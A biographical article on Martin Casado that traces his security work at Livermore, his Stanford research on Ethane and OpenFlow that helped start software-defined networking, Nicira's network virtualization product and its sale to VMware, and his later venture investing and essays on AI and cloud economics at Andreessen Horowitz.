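# Martin Casado: from software-defined networking to venture capital and AI policy

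## From Livermore to software-defined networking, 1998 to 2008

Martin Casado is an American computer scientist, entrepreneur and investor. His doctoral research at Stanford University helped start software-defined networking (SDN), a design in which separate software controls how a network forwards data, instead of the logic built into each device. He later co-founded the networking company Nicira and became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2024 he became a prominent opponent of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models.

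### Lawrence Livermore, 1998 to 2003

Casado's interest in networks grew out of security work for the US government. While studying computer science at Northern Arizona University, he held two internships, one in atmospheric modeling and one on simulation codes, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory in California. Kenneth Ma, who profiled him for the laboratory, reports that the internships helped Casado get a full-time job there, working on simulation codes with government agencies. Casado told Ma it was "probably the best job I have ever had."

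After the attacks of September 11, 2001, laboratory officials asked him to be the technical lead of a program that assessed how vulnerable secure networks were to cyberattack. He researched how to find a network's weaknesses remotely and how to build a network that could carry highly classified operations. He told Ma that doing both gave him a better sense of how hard a network is to secure.

Casado left Livermore in 2003, though he had not planned to. He had applied to Stanford for a master's degree and to the University of California, Davis, for a doctorate, meaning to study while he kept his job. A Stanford professor who had taught him moved his application to the doctoral pile, and Stanford did not let doctoral students in that program work full-time.

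*From Ethane to SDN and Beyond*, a short history from 2019, traces Casado's research question to his time on secure government networks, where ordinary network designs gave no good way to carry out a single security policy. Casado wrote it with Nick McKeown of Stanford and Scott Shenker of the University of California, Berkeley, who were his doctoral advisers and later his co-founders at Nicira.

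### Why security policy was hard to enforce

A network carries data in packets, small blocks labeled with the addresses of the sender and receiver. Each switch or router along the way has a data plane, which forwards packets, and a control plane, which determines where they should go. When a packet arrives on one port, the data plane looks up its destination in a table and sends it out on another port. The control plane determines what that table contains.

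In the networks of the early 2000s, each router ran its own control software, exchanged messages with its neighbors, worked out routes and filled in its own forwarding table. According to *The Road to SDN*, a 2014 history of the field by Feamster, Rexford and Zegura, this tight coupling of control and forwarding made it hard for operators to debug a configuration or predict how traffic would flow. Administrators set up devices one at a time, through interfaces that differed between manufacturers and even between products of the same manufacturer. On the Stanford campus, Casado and colleagues counted about 2,000 switches and routers, each running millions of lines of code, and over 200 people employed to keep the network going.

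The arrangement also made networks harder to secure. Suppose a company wanted to give its sales staff access to its documentation server. There was no single place to record that rule. An administrator had to translate it into filters on particular devices, and the filters referred to addresses and physical ports because the devices had no record of who "sales" was. When somebody moved desks or a cable changed, the filters could stop matching the people they were for. *SANE*, a 2006 paper by Casado, Garfinkel and colleagues, found problems with each of the usual remedies. It argued that an attacker who gets past a firewall at the network's edge can move freely inside, and that filters on each computer fail once an attacker controls the computer. It also objected that every router that calculates routes and applies filters is one more component the whole network has to trust.

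### SANE

The group's first solution, SANE (Secure Architecture for the Networked Enterprise), was strict. By default, a computer on a SANE network could reach only a central controller. To contact anything else, the user first logged in to the controller and requested access to a named service. If the policy allowed it, the controller issued a "capability", a list of the switches that the packets would pass through, encrypted in layers. The sender attached this list to every packet. Each switch could decrypt only its own layer, which told it the next hop, so neither the sender nor any one switch learned the layout of the network.

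The threat model shows where the idea came from. Casado and colleagues wanted protection strong enough for government and military networks, and assumed that attackers could take over switches as well as computers. They also thought companies would be willing to install it, writing that "fork-lift" upgrades, in which an organization replaces its whole network at once, were "not uncommon".

A year later, Casado, Freedman and colleagues (2007) had changed their minds about SANE. *Ethane* described it as difficult to deploy and largely untested, and called the need to replace all the network equipment and alter every computer a significant impediment to adoption. This was slightly unfair, since the SANE paper included a version for unmodified computers. But the switches still had to be replaced, because every packet carried a new kind of header that no switch on the market could read.

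### Ethane, step by step

Ethane kept the central controller but moved the route from the packet to the switches. Computers could then send ordinary packets, and a company could add Ethane switches one by one alongside its existing equipment.

The unit of control is the flow, a set of packets that belong together, such as one connection between two computers. Each Ethane switch holds a flow table, a list of flows with the action to take on each. The switch makes no routing decisions of its own, and only the controller can add entries to the table. The controller is software on a separate machine, with a map of the network and a file of policy rules. Casado and colleagues give this as a sample rule:

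`[(usrc="bob") ∧ (protocol="http") ∧ (hdst="websrv")] : allow;`

The symbol ∧ means "and". The rule permits a flow if the user bob starts it, it uses HTTP (ordinary web traffic), and its destination is the machine registered as "websrv".

An administrator first registers the switches, computers and users in a database with the credentials that identify them: a certificate for a switch, a hardware address for a computer, and a username and password for a person. When a switch starts up, it finds a path to the controller, authenticates itself, opens an encrypted channel and reports its neighbors. The controller builds its map from these reports.

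Next, Bob plugs in his laptop. The switch has no entry for it, so it passes the laptop's packets to the controller. The controller checks the hardware address, assigns the laptop a network address and records both with the laptop's switch port. Bob then opens a browser, gets a login page and enters his password. The sample rule can refer to "bob" only because the controller can now link him to his laptop, its addresses and its switch port.

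Bob then requests a page from the web server. His switch finds no match for the first packet in its flow table and sends it to the controller. The packet meets all three conditions: its source address maps to Bob, its destination port is 80 (the conventional port for web servers), and its destination address belongs to websrv. The action is therefore "allow". The controller computes a route using its map, adds an entry for this flow to the table of every switch on the route, and returns the packet to the first switch. The rest of Bob's packets match the new entries, so they don't go to the controller. The entries expire when the flow goes idle, and the controller can also revoke them earlier.

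If Bob moves to another floor and logs in again, only the record of his location changes, not the rule. If he tries to reach websrv by some other protocol, the rule's second condition fails, so the rule doesn't apply and the controller checks the others. When matching rules conflict, the one nearest the top of the file wins. Ethane let administrators set policy in one place, but that policy could still be loose. The sample policy file that Casado and colleagues print, adapted from the one in use at Stanford, ends with a rule that has no conditions and allows everything. Under that file, Bob's other traffic would go through unless an earlier rule denied it, and the "bob" rule would make a difference only if it came before a broader prohibition.

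A rule could allow a flow, deny it, or send it through an intermediate machine, such as a web proxy for guests on the wireless network. A rule could also let a laptop open connections but block incoming ones.

### The Stanford deployment

The group ran Ethane in Stanford's computer science department for four months before publishing, which is unusual for a research design of this kind. The network had 19 switches, eleven wired and eight wireless, and over 300 registered hosts, including laptops, printers, servers and internet phones. One desktop PC with a 1.6 GHz processor controlled the whole network, using a policy of 132 lines.

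Casado and colleagues measured 30 to 40 new flow requests a second in normal use, with a peak of 750. In tests, the controller set up flows in less than 1.5 milliseconds at loads of up to 11,000 requests a second, so the real network used only a small part of the controller's capacity. They used traffic records from two larger networks to estimate how far the design could scale. A network of 8,000 hosts at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory never exceeded 1,200 flows a second, and one of 22,000 hosts at Stanford peaked below 9,000 new requests a second. They concluded that a single controller could manage a network of over 20,000 hosts.

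That figure is an extrapolation from recorded traffic, and the paper acknowledges that a network of that size would have more rules and more equipment than the test did. Still, the margin was wide, and the PC was modest even for 2007. The deployment was a weaker test of the rules about people, because much of the network consisted of computers on wired ports, which needed only a registered hardware address and no login.

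Centralizing control also creates an obvious point of failure, so the group repeatedly crashed and restarted Ethane's controller while a computer fetched 275 files over the web. The job took 26.17 seconds with no crash, 27.44 with one, and 43.09 with four. Casado and colleagues summarize this as roughly 10 percent per failure, which somewhat understates the delay, since four crashes made the job 65 percent longer. The prototype used the simplest kind of backup, in which a replacement controller starts with no record of who is logged in, and they expected better replication to remove most of the delay. When a link broke, every flow on it had to go back to the controller at once. The network found a new path in under 40 milliseconds, but some packets waited up to a second while the controller worked through the backlog.

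The limitations that the authors list are mostly about what a network can infer from the outside:

- Computers constantly broadcast messages to find printers, addresses and other services. These made up over 90 percent of the flows at Stanford, and Ethane could keep them in check only where the controller had code for the particular protocol.
- If A may talk to B, and B may talk to C, then B can relay messages from A to C whatever the policy says about A and C.
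- The controller takes port 80 to mean web traffic. Two programs that agree to use port 80 for something else will pass as web traffic.
- Where two computers share one switch port, one can forge the other's hardware address.

Bob's rule depends on the third and fourth of these assumptions. The rule prevents an uncompromised machine from making forbidden connections and limits a compromised one to the connections its owner was allowed, but it cannot determine what those connections carry.

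Casado and colleagues found the network much easier to run than they had expected. When they needed to support a new protocol or block a connection, they added a line in one place. This was the largest benefit they reported, and it had little to do with security.

### OpenFlow and NOX

Ethane needed special switches, which the group had built themselves. Others could use the idea only if commercial switches accepted instructions from outside. In their 2019 history, Casado and colleagues recall taking their results to the industry. Software companies reacted mildly because the advantages of software seemed obvious to them. At Cisco, the largest maker of network equipment, the listeners "went red in the face with anger" and told them that it could never work. In the parking lot afterwards, they write, they resolved to make it happen. They started a company, Nicira, in 2007, and also created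 a set of open tools for everyone else.

The first tool was OpenFlow, an open protocol that lets a controller program the flow tables of different makers' switches. McKeown, Anderson and colleagues observe in *OpenFlow*, published in April 2008, that most modern switches already contained flow tables, which manufacturers used for firewalls and traffic statistics. The tables differed in detail but shared many functions. OpenFlow gave outside software access to those shared functions and left everything else in the switch closed. Manufacturers could therefore support it without new hardware, and Feamster and colleagues compare the change to a firmware upgrade.

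An OpenFlow entry consists of a pattern, an action and a set of counters. The pattern matches packets on ten header fields, including the port the packet came in on, the hardware and network addresses at both ends, and the port numbers that indicate the application. Any field can be a wildcard, so one entry can cover a single connection or all the traffic from one computer. The action sends the packet out of a given port, sends it to the controller, or drops it. On a commercial switch, an action can also hand the packet to the switch's normal processing.

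McKeown and colleagues call the OpenFlow switch a generalization of Ethane's. Ethane's switch served a single kind of controller, which admitted or refused flows, while an OpenFlow switch would take entries from any controller, for any purpose. Their main example is a researcher, Amy, who has invented a routing protocol and wants to try it on a working campus network. She runs it in a controller and applies it only to packets from her own PC, while everybody else's traffic takes the normal path. The paper treats security as one application among several. Ethane's switches had to send every new flow to the controller, but OpenFlow removed that requirement because a controller could install broad entries in advance.

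According to NYU lecture notes on Ethane, building on what switches already did meant that the hardware fixed which fields a switch could match and what it could do with them. This shared set of functions later proved too restrictive.

The second tool was NOX, a general platform for controller programs. Ethane's controller was a single program with one job, but NOX let other people write the programs that decided what the network should do. It maintained the view of the whole network and used OpenFlow to fill the flow tables. Its designers compared it to an operating system, which spares programmers from dealing with each make of disk or keyboard. The 2008 paper that introduced NOX had seven authors, including Casado and first author Natasha Gude.

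### Who deserves the credit

Journalists have often given Casado the leading role in the development of software-defined networking. Shein's *The First 10 Years of Software Defined Networking* (2018) describes the closed equipment of 2008 and credits him with starting the change. Enterprise Networking Planet's *OpenFlow SDN Inventor Martin Casado on SDN, VMware, and Software Defined Networking* (2013) calls him the inventor in its title. According to eWeek, Casado himself said that he created OpenFlow while at Stanford.

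The central idea of software-defined networking, separating control from the equipment that carries traffic, is older than any of Casado's papers. Telephone networks had long worked this way. Feamster and colleagues recount that from about 2001, several groups tried to do the same for the internet. An internet standards group produced ForCES, an open interface between control software and forwarding hardware, but the major router makers declined to adopt it. Researchers who worked with network operators designed the Routing Control Platform, which did not need the manufacturers' cooperation because it controlled existing routers through a protocol they already used. AT&T ran a system of this type in its backbone. In 2005, the 4D project proposed redesigning networks from scratch so that central controllers would make all decisions and switches would only forward packets.

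Casado has been open about Ethane's debt to 4D. The Ethane paper states that it followed 4D's lead, and the 2019 history says so too, adding that SDN's roots are "far broader than Ethane". Ethane contributed a working system. According to the NYU notes, 4D set out a vision and a research agenda, while Ethane settled how the switches start up, how users log in and how an administrator writes a rule, and then ran with real users. The notes also suggest that the growth of cloud computing would have brought about SDN in some form. *The Road to SDN*, the best-known history of the field, is partly a participant's account, because Jennifer Rexford is an author of it and of the 4D and OpenFlow papers. It still credits Ethane with the switch design that became the basis of OpenFlow.

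The record of Casado's role in OpenFlow is mixed. The 2008 paper has eight authors, including McKeown and Shenker but not Casado. But McKeown and colleagues name Ethane, on which Casado was first author, as the research that inspired OpenFlow. He also worked on the protocol directly. Ma credits the initial open-source code to Casado and his team of Stanford computer scientists. Version 1.0.0 of the specification dates from December 31, 2009, and the credits in the Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch Specification Version 1.0.0* (2013) list him among 16 contributors, with Brandon Heller as maintainer. The list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show how much each person did. Notes from the weekly OpenFlow meetings at Stanford in 2010, collected in *The Birth of an SDN Unicorn*, record him as one of many engineers from several organizations.

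Calling Casado the "inventor of OpenFlow" is too strong if it means sole inventor, because the Open Networking Foundation's credits and the authorship of the 2008 paper both point to a group effort. His clearest personal claim is to Ethane, which the group then generalized. The Marconi Society's *Networking Researcher and Entrepreneur* (2025), which announced a prize for McKeown, calls McKeown, Casado and Shenker co-inventors of SDN through Ethane and OpenFlow. That seems about right if "SDN" means the movement that took that name in 2009, not the older idea of separating control from forwarding.

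### Honors

Most of Casado's honors are for this work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave him its 2012 Grace Murray Hopper Award, which carries $35,000 and recognizes the outstanding young computer professional of the year. Communications of the ACM cites his part in creating the SDN movement. Dina Katabi of MIT also received the award that year, for research on network congestion. The NEC C&C Foundation gave Casado, McKeown and Shenker an award for SDN and OpenFlow, in 2015 according to an archived encyclopedia entry, *Martin Casado*.

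In 2017 SIGCOMM, the ACM's group for data communication, gave its Test of Time award to the Ethane paper by Casado and his colleagues. The award goes to papers from 10 to 12 years earlier that are still useful. Ethane "ushered in the age of Software-Defined Networking", according to the citation, which Andreessen Horowitz, by then Casado's employer, reprinted with the paper. Livermore has inducted him into its Entrepreneurs' Hall of Fame, and Northern Arizona University gave him an honorary doctorate in 2017.

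## Nicira and VMware, 2007 to 2016

Casado started and sold his first company while still a doctoral student. He and Michael Freedman, a co-author of the Ethane paper, worked on estimating where internet users are located. They started Illuminics Systems in March 2006 and sold it to the geolocation firm Quova that November, according to Freedman's Princeton University CV. According to Retail IT Insights (2007), the technology often let Quova locate users who hid behind a proxy server, which can be a sign of fraud.

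### An architecture without a product

Casado had a faculty offer from Cornell when he finished his doctorate in 2007, but he founded Nicira with McKeown and Shenker instead. Their first investors were individuals, including Ron Conway and Diane Greene. Greene had co-founded VMware, whose software runs many simulated computers, called virtual machines, on one physical server.

The founders first planned to sell a general platform for programming networks, with a controller that would run other companies' switches. Casado and colleagues write that the plan failed because switch makers felt threatened by SDN and did not add a usable OpenFlow interface to their equipment. Casado was harder on the founders in a 2016 podcast from the software company LaunchDarkly, calling them "incredibly naive" and saying they had "an architecture not a product". He could describe how networking would change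 and list the uses of a general platform, but he couldn't name the one product a customer should buy, a problem that better cooperation from the manufacturers would not have solved.

The financial crisis of 2008 forced Nicira to settle on a single bet. Funding was so tight that the company stayed at 12 people for about a year and a half. Casado recalls a month in a "tailspin" before the team stayed up one night and made the decision. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invested soon afterwards. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, writes in his 2016 post *Martin Casado* that he and his partner Ben Horowitz met Casado in 2009, and that a16z became Nicira's first institutional investor.

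Digital News Asia's *Startup lessons from OpenFlow creator Martin Casado* (2014) puts Nicira's first venture round at about $3 million, the second at $10 million and the total at about $50 million. Lightspeed and New Enterprise Associates also invested. Nicira hired Steve Mullaney, a former Cisco executive, as chief executive. Casado was chief technology officer but spent much of his time on customers, investors and sales.

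### What customers would pay for

Nicira bet on network virtualization, which means running many separate software-defined networks over one physical network. Companies were filling their data centers with virtual machines, but their networks were slowing them down. Koponen, Amidon and colleagues (2014), including Casado, report in *Network Virtualization in Multi-tenant Datacenters* that their customers could create a virtual machine in minutes but could wait months for the matching network changes, because administrators still configured network devices one at a time.

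Addresses were another problem. A virtual machine took its address from the part of the physical network where its server sat, so operators couldn't freely move it to another server. Tenants, the customers or departments that share a data center, couldn't bring their own address plans.

Nicira could solve these problems without the switch makers. Each server already ran a virtual switch, software that connected the server's virtual machines and carried all their traffic. A controller could program the virtual switches without changing the hardware, so customers avoided the wholesale replacement that SANE had required.

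Casado also resisted advice to sell hardware. At least one of his investors shared the conventional view that customers and resellers only knew how to trade in "sheet metal". Casado told LaunchDarkly that Nicira would not have survived if it had tied its software to hardware. He said this after the company's very profitable sale, but the reasoning holds up, since the product ran on servers that customers already owned.

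*Virtualizing the Network Forwarding Plane*, by Casado, Koponen and colleagues, describes an early prototype that spread logical switches across hardware switches. The paper suggests several uses, including replacing a carrier's expensive router with a rack of cheap switches. Nicira's eventual product kept the prototype's "network hypervisor", a layer of software that maps logical networks onto physical equipment, but used it only on servers, not on hardware switches.

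### One packet, step by step

Nicira called the product the Network Virtualization Platform (NVP). A tenant configured a logical switch much like a physical one, with ports and security rules. A cluster of controllers turned that configuration into flow entries and sent them to the virtual switches. Tunnels connected the servers. The sending server wrapped each packet in another packet addressed to the receiving server, which unwrapped it.

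Suppose a tenant has a web server on server 1 and a database on server 2. Both are connected to one logical switch, and a rule lets the web server query the database.

1. The web server sends an ordinary packet addressed to the database. The packet enters the virtual switch on server 1.
2. A flow entry matches the port where the packet came in. It labels the packet with the tenant's first logical table and sends it back for another lookup.
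3. The first logical table holds the tenant's security rules. One of them allows the packet, which gets the label of the next table. If the rules forbade it, the virtual switch would drop the packet here, before it reached the physical network.
4. The next table lists the hardware addresses of the tenant's machines. The database's address matches, and the virtual switch records the database's port on the logical switch as the destination.
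5. A further entry links that logical port to server 2. The virtual switch wraps the packet in a tunnel header that includes the logical port, and sends it to server 2's address.
6. The physical network carries the result like any other traffic between two servers.
7. The virtual switch on server 2 reads the logical port, removes the header and passes the original packet to the database.

The labels keep tenants apart because a tenant's entries match only packets that carry the labels of that tenant's tables. Another tenant could therefore use the same addresses on the same two servers. If the database moves to server 3, that server reports the move and the controllers update the entries that lead to the database. The tenant's configuration stays the same, much as Bob's rule in Ethane did when he moved to another floor.

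Unlike Ethane's controller, NVP's controllers computed all the entries in advance and handled no packets, so existing traffic could continue if they failed. Separate machines copied broadcast traffic to the servers that needed it, and others linked logical networks to computers outside the system.

### Open vSwitch and Onix

Nicira had to build its own virtual switch. The usual ones copied standard Ethernet switching, which *Extending Networking into the Virtualization Layer*, by Pfaff, Pettit and colleagues, described as a poor fit for virtual machines. Their alternative, Open vSwitch, was open source, and any SDN controller could program it remotely. It gave Nicira the programmable switch that the manufacturers had not provided, and customers could install it as a software update. It became part of the main Linux kernel in March 2012, according to InternetNews' *VMware Dives into SDN with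 $1.26 Billion Nicira Acquisition* (2012). Its developers later called it the most widely used virtual switch in cloud environments.

The controllers ran on a platform called Onix. Ethane had run on one PC, but a commercial product needed several controllers that shared data and could take over from each other. Koponen, Casado and colleagues (2010) point out in *Onix* that every new network function had previously needed its own way to spread information, discover equipment and recover from failures. Onix provided these services for all functions to share. Nicira developed it with Google, which used it in its own networks, and the paper also has authors from the Japanese company NEC. NVP stored its configuration in Onix's replicated database.

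Nicira's engineers still had to write software on top of Onix to compute the flow entries. At first they wrote code by hand for each kind of change, but the changes could arrive in any order and the code became unmanageable. They replaced it with nlog, a language in which they stated how to derive the entries from the current configuration. When something changed, nlog recomputed only the affected entries.

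### Scale and speed

The 2014 paper describes a test of NVP on a simulated network roughly the size of a large customer's. Three controllers, each with 12 processor cores and 96 GB of memory, managed 3,000 simulated servers with 21 virtual ports apiece, or 63,000 in total. The ports belonged to 7,000 logical switches, and 49,188 of the ports had security rules. The team sent test messages between pairs of ports and checked that permitted ones arrived and forbidden ones did not.

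In the harshest test, they shut down every controller, erased all the flow entries and restarted the system. Full connectivity took nearly an hour to return. One controller computed about 1.8 million entries in roughly the first 20 minutes. Every test message had the correct result throughout when the controllers crashed but the virtual switches kept their entries, and also when a single controller failed. Adding ten ports to the running system raised the computing load by less than 0.5 percent for a few seconds.

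These results support the decision to compute entries in advance. However, the test messages went out in rounds five to six minutes apart, so the test could have missed a short interruption between rounds.

Tunnels also created a speed problem. Network cards normally save the processor work by splitting large blocks of data into packets, but cards at the time couldn't do this for tunneled traffic. Nicira's tunnel format, STT, put a fake header for TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable connections, in front of the data, so the card treated everything behind it as ordinary content. Koponen and colleagues compared STT with GRE, an older format, by sending one stream of data between virtual machines on two servers with 10-gigabit cards, and reported processor load as a share of one core.

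| | No tunnel | STT | GRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (gigabits per second) | 9.3 | 9.3 | 2.4 |
| Processor load, sending | 49% | 49% | 85% |
| Processor load, receiving | 72% | 119% | 183% |

STT matched the untunneled speed but made the receiving server do more work. A single long stream is also relatively easy to handle. Some customers had workloads with many short connections and found the resulting processor load unacceptable, so the developers had to redesign how Open vSwitch cached its forwarding decisions.

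The paper describes the use of OpenFlow, the protocol that had made the group's name, as "a major source of complications". OpenFlow required the controllers to tailor entries to each server, and this work grew with the square of the number of servers, so doubling the servers roughly quadrupled the work. The protocol also had no way to apply a group of related changes together, so a crash could leave a switch with a partial update. The team planned to move the tailoring onto the servers, which would reduce OpenFlow to a local protocol inside each one.

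### The launch and the sale

Nicira presented NVP to the public in early 2012. Horowitz, who sat on Nicira's board, named AT&T, eBay, NTT, Rackspace and Fidelity Investments as customers in a post for a16z. They were still deploying the product at the time.

Nieva noted in *Nicira wants to reinvent routing* (May 2012) that the research firm IDC did not yet track network virtualization sales, and warned that Cisco and Juniper could respond with their own software.

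VMware announced on July 23, 2012 that it would buy Nicira for about $1.26 billion, a third of VMware's 2011 revenue of $3.77 billion. It would pay about $1.05 billion in cash and take over about $210 million in unvested equity awards held by Nicira's staff. VMware was known for separating computing from particular servers, and it wanted to do the same for networks as part of what it called the "software-defined datacenter" (VMware, 2012). It also promised to keep supporting Open vSwitch and other companies' virtualization software. The deal closed in August.

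Horowitz expected the sale to surprise people. He wrote for a16z that day that Nicira had only recently shipped its first production-ready systems and that VMware was buying mainly "a product and a team". VMware's shares fell 4 percent in after-hours trading, according to Associated Press' *Software maker VMware buys Nicira for $1.26B* (2012). Besides the price, investors may have been reacting to VMware's revenue forecast for the quarter, whose midpoint was slightly below what analysts expected.

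### From NVP to NSX

The doubts about fit had some basis. *Brief History of VMware NSX* (2019), a critical account on the networking blog ipSpace, points out that NVP ran on KVM and Xen, two rivals of VMware's virtualization software, so it was "not exactly" what most VMware customers wanted.

VMware launched NSX, the successor to NVP, in August 2013. The main version combined Nicira's controller with VMware's tunneling software, its existing virtual switch and a modified version of its management program. It also added a firewall inside each server's core software, which removed the earlier VMware design's limit of 1 gigabit per second per server. Existing NVP customers got a separate version.

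Many customers used NSX to put firewall rules between individual virtual machines, so that an intruder who took over one could not easily reach the rest. A similar problem had led Casado to SANE.

In 2019 the blog described the main version of NSX as stable and widely used, but criticized VMware for neglecting it in favor of a newer version, NSX-T, that still lacked some features. It also suggested that the Nicira deal may have prompted Cisco to create a competing system, ACI, which would confirm Nieva's warning.

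Casado was chief architect of networking at VMware by June 2013, when VMware (2013) announced his Hopper Award. In 2014 he succeeded Mullaney as general manager of the networking and security business, where he ran product and engineering as well as strategy. He held the job until he left for a16z in 2016.

The best-known sales figures for Casado's time there come from Andreessen's post. Andreessen put the annual revenue run rate of Casado's product family at $600 million at the end of 2015, which is a projection from recent revenue, not a full year's sales. He also reported a six-fold increase in paying customers within three years of the purchase, but gave no starting number. He wasn't a neutral source, since he had funded Casado's company and was announcing him as a new partner. Neither was VMware, whose 2016 history of NSX called it one of the fastest-growing software products in the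 history of technology. By 2019, Casado, McKeown and Shenker were describing NSX as a "multi-billion dollar business".

If these figures are roughly right, VMware did well from the purchase, although NSX also relied on VMware's own technology and sales force. Broadcom has owned NSX since it bought VMware in November 2023 and sells it as part of a larger package, VMware Cloud Foundation.

### Casado's lessons

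Casado told LaunchDarkly that he would never have started Nicira if he had known how hard it would be. Most of the difficulty he describes was commercial. A company with a new kind of product first has to make buyers aware that such a thing exists, which in his experience takes five to seven years. It then has to persuade them that the product is worth paying for, because they have no earlier purchase to compare it with. In a later talk, *Going to Market When No Market Exists*, Casado warned founders against setting a price too early or too low.

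Nicira's market developed slowly. In *Martin Casado on Network Virtualization* (Chao, 2014), Casado said that in 2008 and 2009 most people who had heard of network virtualization thought it was "science fiction". In 2010 only the "lunatic fringe" would try it, and broader adoption came in 2013.

He regards open source as marketing for this kind of product. Engineers who have tried the free software can vouch for a small company with no sales network. He still thought a company needed professional salespeople to close a deal with a large customer.

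At first, customers couldn't say which features they wanted from a product they had never imagined, so Nicira had to decide for them. Casado argued that if a startup takes requests too early, it ends up doing custom work for individual buyers, and if it waits too long, it can miss where the market is going.

Customers also had to reorganize their staff. Once part of the network was software on the servers, a company had to decide whether its network team or its server team would run it, and who would be responsible when something broke. Casado called this "a people thing" in 2014. He later told SiliconANGLE (2017) that he had not accounted for how much effort it takes to change how organizations behave.

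## Investing at Andreessen Horowitz, 2016 to 2026

Andreessen Horowitz announced on February 24, 2016 that Casado was joining as a general partner, a senior member who chooses and manages the firm's investments. Casado and the firm had known each other for years. The firm had invested in Nicira, and Darrow (2016) reports in *VMware Exec Martin Casado Joins Andreessen Horowitz* that Marc Andreessen had also put his own money into the company before setting up the fund.

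The firm wanted somebody who had done every stage of the work. Andreessen's announcement, *Martin Casado*, listed his experience in research, product design, founding a company and running a large business. Peter Levine, another general partner, told Darrow that Casado was unusual in being "both a visionary and a tech founder" who had then built large sales, a reference to his results at VMware. Casado said that "all infrastructure software" interested him, and that selling for VMware had taught him how large companies buy.

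### The infrastructure team

To investors, infrastructure is the software and hardware that other software is built on. Someone who shops online sees the store's application but not the database, servers and network behind it, or the tools its programmers used. Nicira was an infrastructure company. The infrastructure team at a16z now describes its field as "every level of the AI stack", from foundation models (large AI models that other companies build products on) to developer tools, cloud computing, data and security.

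When Casado joined, partners could invest across many fields. Darrow asked whether he might back a mobile game, and Levine told her to ask Casado. The firm later divided itself by field. In *New Funds, New Era*, Horowitz (2024) recalls that a16z began in 2009 with two general partners and $300 million, when investors expected only about 15 companies a year ever to reach $100 million in revenue. He argues that software has since spread so far that each field is now as big as the whole venture market once was, and that it makes no sense to train one person in both games and infrastructure.

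In April 2024 the firm raised $7.2 billion for five strategies, including $1.25 billion for the infrastructure team, which Casado leads. In January 2026 it raised over $15 billion, including another $1.7 billion for infrastructure. In *Why Are We Here?*, Horowitz (2026) put that total at more than 18 percent of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025.

### Why AI companies kept less of their revenue

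Casado also wrote about the economics of the companies he was funding. In *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)* (2020), he and Matt Bornstein, a colleague at a16z, doubted many investors' assumption that AI companies would make money the way software companies do.

Their main measure was gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering a product. A software company writes a program once and sells it many times, so it typically keeps 60 to 80 percent or more. A services firm has to assign staff to each new project and keeps 30 to 50 percent. The AI startups they looked at were often in between, at 50 to 60 percent.

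One reason was computing, because an AI product does a lot of arithmetic for every request and its maker has to retrain the model as the data changes. AI companies often spent 25 percent or more of their revenue on cloud services. Many also spent up to 10 to 15 percent on people who cleaned and labeled training data. A company with both costs at those levels would have spent 35 to 40 percent of its revenue before paying for customer support. Casado and Bornstein thought that cutting one of these costs tended to raise the other, because either a model or a person has to handle every input.

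New customers also brought new work. Users can type almost anything into an AI product, and in some products rare requests accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the intended functions. Two carmakers checking parts for defects might need different training data just because their cameras were in different places. Competition was also a problem because researchers published new model designs openly and customers often owned the data.

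Casado and Bornstein therefore advised founders to share one model among all customers, choose narrow tasks, and plan for running costs that would never fall as low as those of ordinary software. They even suggested selling the complete service, such as translation instead of translation software.

The evidence was thin because the AI margins came from "several interviews with founders of AI startups", while the software margins came from public companies. Determined AI, which sold AI infrastructure, replied in *What Andreessen Horowitz Got Wrong About AI*. It called the argument "myopic" for investors who plan five to seven years ahead, and said that high costs were a sign of immature technology and would come down.

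Casado himself revised part of the argument in August 2023. He and his a16z colleague Sarah Wang wrote in a16z's *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* that "things look very different" for generative AI. They thought older AI had worked well enough but had rarely made a good business, while the new models combined high performance with very fast adoption.

The point about running costs has held up better. Stripe (2026), the payments company, forecast in November that running AI models would become the largest operating expense of knowledge-intensive companies. Stripe sells tools for managing that expense, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem. But the forecast could hold even if prices fall, because usage can grow faster than prices drop. Raghu Raghuram, a former VMware chief executive now at a16z, has given the example of a chat that needs 100 tokens (the units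 of text that a model processes) and an AI agent that needs several thousand.

Later evidence on competition is mixed. OpenRouter, which Casado's team funded, lets customers switch among more than 400 models through one interface, a business that makes sense only if models are at least partly interchangeable. But the best models have become far harder to copy. The 2020 essay put the cost of training a model at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. In August 2026, Casado put it at $3 billion to $5 billion for a frontier model, according to Dong (董) in *顶尖风投a16z*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

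### The cost of the cloud

A year after the AI essay, Casado turned to the margins of ordinary software companies. Most of them rent computers from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Wang and Casado (2021), in *The Cost of Cloud, a Trillion Dollar Paradox*, argued that renting is the right choice for a startup but can become very expensive once the company is large and growing more slowly. They estimated the damage in three steps:

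1. Fifty of the largest public software companies spent about $8 billion a year on cloud services.
2. Experts told them that the same work costs a third to a half as much on a company's own equipment. A saving of half would add $4 billion a year to profits.
3. The stock market valued these companies at 24 to 25 times their gross profit, so $4 billion in extra profit would be worth about $100 billion in market value.

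For all large public companies that could make similar savings, the estimate rose to over $500 billion.

"The Cost of Cloud, a Trillion Dollar Paradox," a 2021 essay by Casado and Sarah Wang, used Dropbox as its main example. The file storage company began moving most of its workloads off the public cloud in 2016 and saved nearly $75 million over two years. Its gross margin rose from 33 percent in 2015 to 67 percent in 2017, although Dropbox attributed part of the increase to higher revenue.

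Wang and Casado wrote that a company would be crazy not to start in the cloud and "crazy if you stay on it", but they did not tell companies to leave. They recommended tracking cloud spending as closely as any other measure of performance. They also advised engineers to design systems that could be moved later, and perhaps to move only the heaviest work. Even the companies they spoke to that were most determined to leave had kept 10 to 30 percent or more of their work in the cloud.

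The $4 billion estimate is easier to defend than the $100 billion one, which depends on stock prices in May 2021. If the market had valued the companies at 12 times gross profit, the loss would have been about half as large. The high valuations also reflected expected growth, and Wang and Casado concede that leaving the cloud can distract a company and slow its growth, so a company could save money and still lose market value. Some of the evidence came from Thomas Dullien, a co-founder of a company that sold cloud optimization. Wang and Casado had an interest too, because they invest in infrastructure and ended by describing cheaper computing as perhaps the largest opportunity in that field.

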